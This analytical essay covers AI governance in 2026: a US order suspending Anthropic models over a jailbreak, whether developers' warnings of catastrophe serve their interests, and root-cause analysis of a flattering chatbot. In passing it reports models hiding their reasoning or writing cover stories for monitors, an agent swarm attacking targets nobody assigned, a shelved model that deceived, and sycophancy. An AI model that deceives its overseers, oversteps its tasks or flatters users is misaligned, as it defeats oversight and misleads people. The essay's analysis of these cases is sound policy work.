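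The two sides describe June 12 differently. An Anthropic source told Axios that officials called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw both models, citing a national security threat without giving details (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). The White House adviser David Sacks said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Nolan, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

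Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal, and an export rule does nothing to stop that. Amodei realized that the models would have to go offline and called Lutnick back that night. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

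Officials therefore wanted more than the letter's stated danger required. The Commerce Department controls exports, and it described a danger that export law would let it act on. This is good evidence that the department's legal powers shaped how it defined the risk, though officials may also have really feared foreign spies. Nolan notes a report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. The evidence for this was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised it with the company.

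Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow jailbreak that had exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. The company later reported that every model it tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the code that exploited one of them. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

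Anthropic was measuring how much the jailbreak added to the tools attackers already had, which was very little. Officials were worried about what else might get out of a model they considered more capable than any other on the market. For them, a jailbreak that did little harm could still expose a flaw that needed fixing. Anthropic replied that its safeguards deliberately block many harmless requests as a margin of safety, and that the technique had unlocked only requests within that margin, not the dangerous ones.

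Settling this would require showing whether the same technique, or a similar one, could unlock more dangerous abilities. The government said it had run its own tests but did not publish them. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations and the evidence of a military intelligence risk. They also asked whether unrestricted models had the same capability.

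Everyone involved had other interests. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The administration was already fighting the company in court over Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. CFR, a foreign policy think tank, notes that some people saw the order as a continuation of that dispute. Amazon's warning threatened the value of its own investment, so it is more likely to have been sincere, though not necessarily correct.

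On June 26 the Commerce Department let more than 100 selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new safeguard that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and more information about jailbreaks.

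The US government and Anthropic disagreed about how bad the original flaw had been. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had rejected the company's first changes as inadequate. Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be accurate if the agencies wanted this flaw fixed regardless of how strong the safeguards were otherwise.

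Anthropic then proposed that the industry score jailbreaks on four criteria: how much they add to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack they allow, how little effort an attack would need, and how easily others could find the technique. The first criterion is the comparison Anthropic had made in its own defence. It is sensible to measure this, but a government that adopted the scale would also accept much of Anthropic's position in the June dispute.

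Who can order a model's withdrawal, and on what grounds, also remained unsettled after July 1. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, until officials approved a broad launch in early July. The Center for American Progress, a frequent critic of the administration, says this is effectively licensing, but accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

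### When no public body has the duty

Public bodies have good reason to define risk by their legal duties. An agency that stays within its mandate is easier for courts and legislators to check, and its staff are more likely to understand the dangers they act on. The June order against Anthropic illustrates what can happen when an agency goes beyond its mandate. Export control experts told Reuters that export rules do not cover remote use, which is how people use these models. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the order as an unprecedented use of export control laws. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein called it a "standardless export letter". Even Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with a fair and transparent process.

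This defence works for a single agency but much less well for a government as a whole, because legislators decide each agency's duties. If every agency correctly says that a harm is someone else's job, the harm can go unaddressed even though no official has failed to do their own job.

Emotional dependence on chatbots is hard to assign to any one government body. Under the EU's tiers, it mostly triggers a duty to tell users they are talking to a machine. The British institute studies how AI influences people but cannot order a company to change its product. CAISI's instructions don't mention it, and American states have had to rely on general consumer law after people were hurt. A gradual concentration of power in one company is even harder to assign. Competition authorities could act against some of it, but their powers concern markets, and a company could also gain political influence or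 control over public services.

Kyle's letter made such gaps visible by naming the harm that the institute would not focus on and the programmes that were supposed to deal with it. Members of Parliament could then ask whether those programmes were adequate. Lutnick's statement on CAISI did not give Congress the same information.

Governments also need to hear about harms that no agency has been assigned to handle. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed 24 countries' preparedness for frontier AI risks and found that fewer than 30 percent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Even where such arrangements exist, a report can be lost or misdirected if the form lists only the categories that the receiving agency already regulates.

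## Are developers' warnings of catastrophe explained by their interests?

Leading figures at OpenAI and Anthropic warned in September 2026 that AI was advancing faster than anyone could make it safe. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote that no lab had made enough progress on monitoring its models, or on *alignment* (getting AI to do the right thing by human standards), to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (Pachocki, 2026). Six days later, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly (Amodei, 2026).

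Amodei gave two reasons. AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors since about the summer, and in the Hugging Face break-in, a swarm of agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the internet with a *botnet* (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

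Both men asked for rules that would bind their own companies. Pachocki wants auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce safety standards that developers must meet before they continue. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside every frontier company, companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian states. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself.

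Many people suspected a commercial motive for the warnings. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. The analysts and former government evaluators interviewed for *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, thought the companies wanted public favour and a say in their own oversight. A shorter version, *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI’s controlled* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026), quotes Harrison Rolfes of the research firm PitchBook, who expected the largest companies to build a "moat" against smaller competitors and cite safety as the reason. Stokel-Walker's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) points out that the warnings came just as cheaper Chinese models were eroding the American companies' lead.

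President Trump and a Chinese state newspaper explained the warnings in ways that are hard to reconcile. Trump called the talk of danger a hoax designed to help China. Global Times' *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026) accused the companies of trying to keep their dominance over Chinese and other rivals.

### What the charge predicts

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, published in October, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) answers the critics and sorts their theories into hype, distraction and regulatory capture. A milder theory, which Alexander does not list, is that company leaders believe what they say but notice some dangers more readily than others. The four theories make different predictions.

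| Version | What the company is doing | What we should see if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Making its product sound powerful | Calmer views in private; little public talk of defects |
| Distraction | Drawing attention away from harms it already causes | Warnings that avoid recent incidents |
| Regulatory capture | Seeking rules that hurt rivals more than itself | Support for restrictions on cheaper competitors |
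| Selective attention | Reporting a sincere but partial view | The same views in private; remedies that leave the company in business |

Advertising is a poor explanation for Pachocki's essay. OpenAI's main way of catching a misbehaving model has been to read its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Pachocki admits that OpenAI can rely on this less and less, partly because the models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. A business about to give an AI agent access to its accounts would not find this reassuring. Investors might react differently, and the AP's sources suggested that the companies wanted to look like the careful leaders of a dangerous industry. That kind of advertising is more plausible, since a company can admit a defect and still look careful.

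Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the AP that talk of extinction distracts from dangers that already exist, such as military systems that use AI to kill people. This distraction could occur even if nobody intended it. The charge of neglect fails for one subject on the AP's own list, uncontrolled hacking incidents, because Amodei based much of his argument for slowing down on one of them and noted that similar, less severe ones had happened at Anthropic.

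The timing gives some support to regulatory capture as an explanation. On July 16 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an *open-weight* model, which anybody can download and run. According to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026), it displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched coding leaderboard within a day. But the Hugging Face break-in and the acceleration that Amodei describes also came to light that summer. The companies' stakes and their knowledge changed at the same time, so we can't tell from the dates which change prompted the warnings.

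Their lobbying is more informative. A company that wanted to use safety to shut out Chinese competitors should favour restrictions on Chinese models. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models* describes a letter in which 179 AI companies urged the Trump administration not to restrict Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI and Google later joined it. Amodei, by contrast, wants the United States to keep its export controls while it seeks cooperation with China. This would help Anthropic commercially, but Amodei would also want it if, as both essays state, he fears that authoritarian states will build powerful AI first.

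A limit on the pace of AI might not affect small companies far behind the frontier, so it would do little to protect the leaders from them. But if every leading company slowed down by the same amount, whoever was ahead would stay ahead. Amodei openly acknowledges this appeal, writing that coordination would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) makes nearly the opposite charge, that companies use safety tools such as benchmarks and alignment techniques to steer regulators away from mandatory law and towards voluntary standards. That may describe much of what companies did before 2026, but it doesn't predict that a chief executive would ask for legislation. If critics treat both a request for binding rules and a preference for voluntary ones as proof of self-interest, no behaviour could count as evidence against their charge. They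 could ask instead whether a proposed rule would reduce the danger. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) applied this standard to American measures in July and concluded that some might help OpenAI and Anthropic "jockey for position" while doing very little to govern what AI can do.

### Are outsiders equally worried?

Alexander's first reply is that experts without ties to big companies are just as concerned. He cites a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at major AI conferences. By Alexander's account, over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Seventy-two percent wanted safety research to be a higher priority.

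These figures are good evidence that the fear did not originate in a plan to sell shares in 2026. They don't show that outsiders are as worried as company staff, because that would require asking staff the same question. Surveys also include only people who choose to answer. If, to use invented numbers, 35 percent of all researchers held the worried view and were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, they would make up 52 percent of the answers (0.70 ÷ 1.35). The worry would be common among researchers, but not the majority view.

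Alexander also points to Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning. Hinton and Bengio have turned to warning the public, while LeCun, who runs an AI company worth $3 billion, isn't worried. Alexander writes that neither Hinton nor Bengio had an affiliation with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until 2023. He resigned in order to speak out, so the error barely weakens Alexander's argument.

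A larger difficulty is that many of these people know one another. Alexander cites Paul Christiano as a researcher who left OpenAI to found an alignment non-profit. In 2017, Christiano and Amodei made up OpenAI's two-person safety team, and they had already written a well-known paper on AI safety together. Christiano's later warnings were therefore not independent of Amodei's ideas, even though they were free of OpenAI's interests. Academics who attend the same conferences and read the same papers could likewise make the same mistake while working for different employers. But people with common training can still disagree, as LeCun does.

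Alexander's second reply is that company leaders held these views before they had companies. In October 2013, when Amodei did not work in technology, he took part in a debate about the risk from superintelligence; the transcript is 62 pages long. In a 2017 interview, while working at OpenAI, he said he feared an arms race in which companies neglect safety and hoped to get them to cooperate. So he had described both the danger and the outline of the 2026 remedy years before founding Anthropic.

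This record makes it very hard to believe that Amodei invented the danger for investors. It is weaker evidence about his motives for demanding a slowdown, because that demand was new. Amodei writes that slowing AI made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak for anyone to learn much from the extra time. He also now has a financial reason to keep a belief he originally formed without one, since Anthropic recruits people partly on its reputation for caution.

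The last reply, that these plots would be "incredibly dumb", works better against some versions than others. Announcing that a product's makers can't reliably control it would be a foolish way to advertise it, especially while state prosecutors are collecting evidence for consumer protection suits. But a developer that is ahead of its competitors would not be foolish to propose that everybody slow down equally.

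### How much a warning should change someone's mind

Probability theory offers a way to discount an interested speaker without ignoring them. Suppose the question is whether AI development at its current pace carries a serious danger of catastrophe. A statement should change a listener's odds according to how much more likely the speaker was to make it if the danger is real than if it is not:

odds after = odds before × P(statement | real) / P(statement | not real).

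The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of hearing a warning if the danger is real, divided by the probability of hearing it if the danger isn't real. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the danger is real, or odds of 1 to 9, and then hears a warning from a chief executive who profits by giving it. If such a person would warn 90 percent of the time when the danger is real and 60 percent of the time when it isn't, the ratio is 1.5. The odds become 1.5 to 9, so the listener should move to about 14 percent. An academic with nothing to gain might warn less often in either case, but the ratio could be higher.

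In a third kind of case, the speaker gives something up. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on September 28, 2026, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Journal described more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks.

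All the probabilities in this table are invented.

| Evidence | Probability if the danger is real | Probability if it is not | Ratio | Belief, starting at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An executive who profits from warning | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 14% |
| An academic with nothing at stake | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3 | 25% |
| A company that shelves a product, purely on safety grounds | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6 | 40% |
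| The same company, with a 10% chance of shelving it for other reasons | 0.37 | 0.145 | 2.6 | 22% |

The last row is closer to OpenAI's situation. The company was already defending itself against Florida's lawsuit, so it had legal reasons to avoid releasing a model that deceived people. It may also have given up little by shelving the model, because it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Even a small chance of an ordinary motive greatly weakens the evidence, since a sacrifice is persuasive only when few other things could explain it. The shelving is also better evidence that this model behaved badly than that the next few generations could cause a catastrophe.

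Personal sacrifice is also limited as evidence because it can show that somebody is sincere, but sincere people make mistakes. In September an Anthropic engineer, Jacob Coxon, resigned and called for a pause, probably giving up millions of dollars in shares. Suppose that people in Coxon's position come to believe in the danger 80 percent of the time if it is real and 40 percent of the time if it isn't, and that only believers resign, at the same rate in both cases. A resignation is then twice as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't, and that ratio doesn't depend on how much money the person gives up.

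The same arithmetic shows why a motive doesn't refute a claim. If Anthropic would issue the same warning whether or not the danger existed, the ratio is 1 and the listener's estimate stays at 10 percent. The estimate would fall only if Anthropic were *more* likely to warn when there was no danger. A critic who uncovers a financial motive has therefore found a reason to disregard the warning, but still needs other evidence about the risk. The motive doesn't support the claim either. An interested speaker may be right, but listeners would have to learn that from something else, such as a test that outsiders can repeat.

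Self-interest is as much a reason to discount reassurances about AI as it is to discount warnings. Investors and founders at a San Francisco technology event in October were "ebullient" about Trump's hands-off policy, according to KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026). They would probably play down the danger whether or not it was real. LeCun's company gives him an interest too, but that doesn't show his optimism is wrong, any more than Anthropic's share sale shows that Amodei's pessimism is wrong.

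Another expert's agreement adds evidence only to the extent that the expert reached that view independently. Two academics with a likelihood ratio of 3 each should move the listener from 10 to 50 percent if they are independent, but only to 25 percent if one simply repeats the other. Amodei and Christiano fall somewhere in between because their careers overlap, and so do many of the 1,580 researchers because they share similar training, though nobody has measured how independent their views are.

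### What employees say in private

At least some of the people who work on the models seem more worried than executives' public statements suggest, the opposite of what we would expect if the executives were exaggerating. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies, who said that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released.

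The sources described models that were hard or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some of the most advanced ones hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some employees thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted companies to stop training new models entirely. Several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared those executives would choose profit over safety.

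This damages the advertising theory. Mills's article appeared days after Anthropic's stock market debut, and a report that a company may never be able to sell its best products is unlikely to raise its share price. The sources also had access to models that outside academics haven't seen. But frightened employees have more reason than contented ones to talk to a journalist, and two dozen anonymous sources can't establish what "many" of their colleagues think.

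OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company might hold back even when this cost it money, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. If the employees are right about their executives, the interest to worry about is the one that leads a company to release too soon, and it would make public warnings too mild.

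### What divides the worried from the sceptics

Accusations about motive assume that one side is not arguing in good faith. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) set motives aside and looked for where the arguments themselves diverge, using 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview show, from April 2018 to March 2026.

Koçak and colleagues used language models to break each guest's opinions into a conclusion and the premises behind it, including premises the guest had left unstated. Each premise was a present fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value. They then used the models to pair optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones and look for premises that could not both be true. They call a disagreement a *root* if it does not depend on any other. In one pair, LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard human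 extinction as unacceptable but differ over how gradually AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from a failure.

On existential risk, 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs contained incompatible conclusions. Forecasts made up 10.7 percent of the premises in these arguments but 25.7 percent of the root disagreements, and claims about causes made up 28.6 percent of the premises but 40.1 percent of the root disagreements. Present facts made up 38.6 percent of the premises but only 19.0 percent of the root disagreements. Values also made up a smaller share of the root disagreements, 11.1 percent, than of the premises.

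Disagreements about forecasts were even more common in arguments about jobs, where they were nearly half of the root disagreements. Arguments about AI companions differed because guests also disagreed about what counts as a real human connection, but that debate was too small for the difference to be statistically reliable.

The guests on one podcast do not represent everyone with a view on AI, and the reasons people give in an interview may not be the ones that convinced them. The models that did the sorting included Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and both companies are parties to the dispute. But two people who checked 200 of the extracted arguments found nothing invented and had no reservations about 196 of them.

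The result does not show that anyone is unbiased. Interests can influence a belief most easily where facts are scarce, and far fewer facts constrain a forecast about superintelligence than a count of last year's accidents. An executive could sincerely choose the more convenient of two defensible forecasts. That would look the same as what Koçak and colleagues found, so selective attention is harder to rule out than a plot.

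### The danger and the remedy

Selective attention has the most support of the four versions, and the signs of it are clearer in what the companies propose than in the danger they describe. Amodei considers stopping AI development neither feasible nor desirable. Pachocki writes that OpenAI directs its research towards self-improving AI because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. Coxon and some of the employees Mills interviewed accept much the same account of the danger but reject that conclusion. An executive's judgment and interest are hardest to separate on the premise that their own company should remain among the leaders.

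Pachocki's essay also has telling omissions: military uses of AI and the people who came to harm while talking to ChatGPT. Yet it praises the chatbot's health information, which eight states called dangerous in court five weeks later. Pachocki does say the essay covers only what he considers most urgent.

Some consumer groups believe the warning but distrust the developers who give it. In a September 16 letter to the US Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and its co-signers wrote that advanced AI presents "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". Some of the signatories exist to warn about such risks, but Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, which also signed, do not. The signatories asked for binding standards set by government, mandatory independent audits and the freedom of states to pass stronger laws. Pachocki and Amodei also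 want binding standards, so much of the remaining disagreement is about who writes them.

Some insiders told Mills that companies should keep their strongest models to themselves and sell only limited products based on them. That might protect the public from misuse by customers, but it would also leave the world's most capable AI with a few executives. In his essay, Pachocki does warn of extreme concentration of power when "a few people operating a large computer" can do the work of thousands of experts, but he proposes no specific check on the people who run OpenAI's computers.

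## What makes something a root cause and not a symptom seen from one place?

People who agree that an AI system did harm often disagree about the cause, and each may call their own answer the root cause. The label is hard to check because every cause has causes of its own. ChatGPT flattered its users in April 2025 partly because OpenAI had begun to train it on their thumbs-up ratings. But OpenAI had a reason for using the ratings, and that reason had a cause too. Anyone who investigates a failure has to stop tracing causes at some point, and where they stop may depend more on their job than on the failure.

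### How investigators decide to stop

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, argued in 1990 that investigators work backwards from an accident until they run out of information, find an abnormal event so familiar that it seems to need no explanation, or find something they know how to fix. A *stop rule* is an investigator's criterion, usually unstated, for ending the search.

What counts as familiar or curable depends on a person's role. Suppose a worker at a chemical plant opens the wrong one of two identical valves and a tank overflows. Another operator, who has mixed up those valves before, may blame the short-staffed shift. A designer knows how to make handles with different shapes, so he stops looking for causes when he gets to the valves. A judge has to decide whether somebody neglected a duty, so she stops at the worker or at a manager who ignored complaints. The three could name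 different causes even if they agreed about everything that happened that day.

Rasmussen also distinguished between the purposes of an investigation, because each has its own rule for when to stop. Someone who wants to explain an accident can stop when nothing about it is surprising any more. Someone who wants to assign blame looks for a person who made a mistake and could have acted otherwise. Someone who wants to improve the plant continues until they find something they can change. They may look beyond the person who made the mistake, since dismissing one worker leaves two identical valves in place. In interviews with 22 accident investigators in Sweden, researchers found that many stopped at causes that already had a practical remedy.

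*Event analysis and the problem of causality* (Rasmussen, 1991) points out that the choice of stop rule, which determines when an investigation stops tracing causes back, has ethical and legal implications. If engineers write a report to improve a plant and a court later uses it to assign blame, the worker closest to the last fixable step could look like the culprit.

Historians face the same choice. In *Causal Laws and Causal Analysis* (1957), the philosopher William Dray separates two tests that people often confuse. The first is whether the event would have happened without the supposed cause. The second is whether that condition deserves attention when many others were just as necessary. Historians who argue over whether Hitler's invasion of Poland or Chamberlain's pledge to defend it caused the Second World War may agree that both were necessary. Dray thinks they are arguing about who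 was to blame. Historians don't list the fact that lightning didn't strike Hitler on August 31, 1939 as a cause, because nobody expected it to.

### Do the causes come from the manual?

An organization can build a stop rule into its procedures. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) compared eight accident investigation manuals on their assumptions about how accidents happen, the kinds of factors they told investigators to consider, and the activities that made up an investigation.

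All eight manuals used what Lundberg and colleagues call complex linear models, in which several chains of events and underlying weaknesses combine to produce an accident. The factors were generally human, technical, organizational or related to information. Lundberg and colleagues concluded that the causes investigators find reflect their manual's model of accidents, and that organizations then typically fix those specific causes. IChemE, the chemical engineers' institution, says in its guidance on accident analysis that people who use such models are rarely aware of them.

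The conclusion is plausible, but comparing manuals can't fully establish it. All eight manuals used the same broad type of model, so the comparison could not show whether a different type would lead investigators to other causes. Testing that would require having investigators with different manuals analyze the same accident.

In October 2010, a patient recovering from heart valve surgery died in a Swedish university hospital. Her intensive care unit had run short of beds, so doctors moved her to another unit for the night, and a nurse later found her lifeless. The hospital, the national health regulator and the Swedish Accident Investigation Authority all investigated. Wrigstad, Bergström and Gustafson (2017) compared the three reports in *One event, three investigations*, expecting that bodies with different public functions might find different causes.

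The hospital and the accident authority found very similar causes, though the hospital took four months and wrote 14 pages while the authority took 33 months and wrote 81. Each listed four causes, such as a poor handover between staff and weak routines for using the heart monitor, all from inside the hospital and roughly the last six hours of the patient's life. The regulator, which mainly reviewed the hospital's work, accepted the same account. It noted that bed shortages recur wherever surgeons operate on hearts and lungs, but none of the three organizations investigated why.

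This counts against a simple claim that role determines the cause. But the three investigations weren't fully independent, because the hospital's report was a main source for the other two. Wrigstad and colleagues also already believed that investigators choose causes, and wanted them to look at the whole health system, so they were primed to notice that none of them had.

The bodies differed more in their remedies. The hospital proposed changes to procedures and staff behaviour. The accident authority, which by law may make recommendations only to regulators, told the regulator to make sure the hospital had a safety management system.

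Role mattered more in the investigations of a plane crash that Sidney Dekker, a writer on accident investigation, describes in *The Field Guide to Human Error Investigations* (2002). The country's aviation authority, which employed the air traffic controller, said the controller had played no part and the pilots had misused the automation. The airline blamed the controller's inattention and poor English, along with a faulty navigation database and a lack of radar. Unlike the Swedish bodies, each of these investigators had someone else to blame and its own staff to protect. That may explain why role mattered more here, but two cases aren't enough to be sure, and Dekker presumably chose this one for its sharp contrast.

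### Four accounts of one flattering chatbot

The table shows how people in four jobs would probably explain the GPT-4o episode, based on what is known about the April 2025 update. Nobody has asked people in different jobs to investigate the episode using the same evidence.

| Investigator | Where the search stops | Remedy | Question left unasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trainer | Users' ratings helped weaken the signal that had limited flattery | Rebalance the rewards and retrain | Why did the company want users' ratings in training? |
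| Product manager | Test users liked the update, and no test for flattery could block it | Add a test that can stop a launch | Why did daily return visits count as success? |
| Regulator | No specific rule made the company test for harm to vulnerable users | Require tests and warnings, with penalties | Why was a flattering model worth releasing? |
| Economist | The company gains from heavy use but doesn't bear most of the harm | Make the company pay, through liability or a tax | Why do people like to be flattered? |

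The trainer stops at a cause that trainers can change in a few days. Asking why the company wanted the ratings would lead to decisions the trainer doesn't control. The product manager can add a test without questioning the usage targets that managers have to meet. The regulator looks for a missing duty because regulators write and enforce duties. The economist goes furthest back but also stops, at people's tastes, which economists usually take as given.

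The economist's incentives could lead to the product manager's usage targets, which could lead to the trainer's rewards. The missing test and the missing law are outside that chain because they didn't make the model flattering, though a test or a law might have kept it from the public. So people who kept asking "why?" would not all reach the same cause, because "why did the model flatter people?" and "why did nobody stop it?" have different answers.

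Some later events help us judge the four accounts. When OpenAI went back to the March version, the worst of the flattery disappeared, which supports the trainer's account. But a milder form remained, so the April change explains the sudden increase better than it explains the flattery as a whole. OpenAI then added tests, and its October model did much better on difficult conversations. The tests may have helped, but OpenAI also changed the model's training and wrote the tests itself. The best evidence for the economist's account is the "Code Orange" over a safer model that wasn't connecting with users. It shows that commercial pressure continued after the fix, but not that the pressure brought the flattery back.

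### The case against root causes

Dekker denies that root causes exist, and says a root cause is "simply the place where you stop looking any further". Airlines, hospitals and power plants have many layers of protection, so an accident requires several things to go wrong together. Each is necessary and only the whole set is sufficient, so calling one of them the root cause is the investigator's choice.

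Suppose an accident requires four protections to fail at once, and each fails independently one time in ten. The accident then happens once in 10,000 operations. Halving the failure rate of any one protection halves the number of accidents, so the engineers have no reason, from these rates, to call one failure the root cause and the other three contributing factors.

Erik Hollnagel, a co-author of the study of manuals, goes further in *Some myths about industrial safety* (2015), arguing that investigators construct causes through a tacit social agreement, often based on tradition. Many accidents come from brief combinations of ordinary conditions that are gone by the time the investigator arrives. If so, investigations will tend to find lasting causes, such as worn tyres after a car crash, rather than the rain or the driver's tiredness. Surfing Complexity's *Not causal chains, but interactions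 and adaptations* (2025), a software engineer's blog post about a British government guide to accident investigation, similarly argues that root cause analysis rests on a wrong model of how complex systems fail.

Sceptics of root causes can point to Judge Virgil Moshansky's inquiry into the 1989 crash of an Air Ontario plane at Dryden, Canada. The pilot had taken off with ice and snow on the wings, but the inquiry declined to name a probable cause. Instead it made 191 recommendations, on subjects from how the airline chose its managers to mergers in the aviation industry. This approach avoids blaming one pilot for a whole system's failures. But a government that can carry out only 20 of the recommendations still has to rank them, and the claim that all the causes were necessary won't help it do that.

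Dekker also ranks causes in practice. The *Field Guide* calls human error a symptom of trouble "deeper inside a system", which makes sense only if some causes are deeper than others. One example is spoilers, the panels that rise from a plane's wings to help it brake after landing. Pilots sometimes forget to arm them, and investigators put this down to human error. But the procedure tells pilots to wait until the landing gear has locked, which can take half a minute on some older planes. Dekker argues that punishing or replacing people leaves the potential for the same error in place. An experiment that changed one cause and left the other alone could show this to be false.

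The arithmetic is different for a cause shared by all four failures. Suppose a staff shortage had raised each failure rate from 5 percent to 10. Ending the shortage would halve all four rates, and accidents would fall from one in 10,000 operations to one in 160,000. All four failures are still necessary for an accident, and none is the root cause, but ending the shortage behind them would prevent 15 of every 16 accidents, while halving the failure rate of a single protection would prevent only 8.

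Hollnagel's point about brief combinations of conditions is a serious problem for an investigator who works backwards from a wreck, but less so for an engineer who asks in advance what better tyres would do on wet roads. *Safety-III* (2026) disputes Hollnagel's picture of traditional safety work on similar grounds, arguing that engineers have always tried mainly to prevent accidents rather than analyse them afterwards.

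### A test for deeper causes

*Interventionism*, an influential approach in the philosophy of science, starts from the idea that people can use causes to control their effects. Roughly, if C is a genuine cause of E, then changing C in the right way should change E (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causation and Manipulability*). Dray gives the example of Florence Nightingale, who could have learned that dirt causes disease without knowing anything about germs. If disease fell when her nurses cleaned a hospital and rose when they stopped, she had good grounds for calling dirt a cause.

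Interventionism suggests a definition of "root cause", although it doesn't use the term. One cause is deeper than another if changing it would prevent more kinds of failure, under more conditions.

Those two requirements can conflict. Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018), in *Stability, Breadth and Guidance*, point out that a nearer cause often produces its effect in more circumstances than a more distant one. Pregnancy can cause a blood clot in the lungs, but only by causing thrombosis, which also has other causes, such as smoking. Thrombosis can therefore lead to a clot in the lungs in smokers and pregnant women alike, and preventing it protects both. But a more distant cause may have several bad effects, so removing it can bring wider benefits. Quitting smoking, for example, reduces the risk of both thrombosis and lung cancer. An investigator who assumes that the earliest cause is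 always the deepest could miss the better place to act.

We can apply the definition to a simplified chatbot company whose managers set a target for daily use. To meet it, engineers give more weight to users' ratings, which makes the model flattering, and the app sends reminders to come back, which keep some people up at night. Flattery can also have other causes, such as the text the model learned from.

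```
usage target --> weight on users' ratings --> flattery --[release test]--> delusions
     |                                           ^
     |                          other sources ---+
     |
     +--> reminders to come back --> lost sleep
```

Let *b* stand for a background condition, *p*(*b*) for its probability, *h* for a kind of harm and *w*(*h*) for how much that harm matters. The depth of a cause X is then the harm that changing it would prevent, averaged over the conditions:

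*D*(X) = Σ *p*(*b*) Σ *w*(*h*) [P(*h* if X stays as it is, given *b*) − P(*h* if X changes, given *b*)].

Suppose that the flattery is equally likely to come from users' ratings or from another source, that both harms matter equally, and that each is certain to happen unless somebody prevents it.

| Change | Prevents, if ratings cause the flattery | Prevents, if something else does | *D* | *D* without lost sleep |
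|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give ratings less weight | Delusions | Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Block flattering models before release | Delusions | Delusions | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Drop the usage target | Delusions and lost sleep | Lost sleep | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The usage target is the deepest cause in this example. But if the investigator leaves lost sleep out of the diagram, the missing release test ranks first and the target ties for last, even though nothing about the company has changed.

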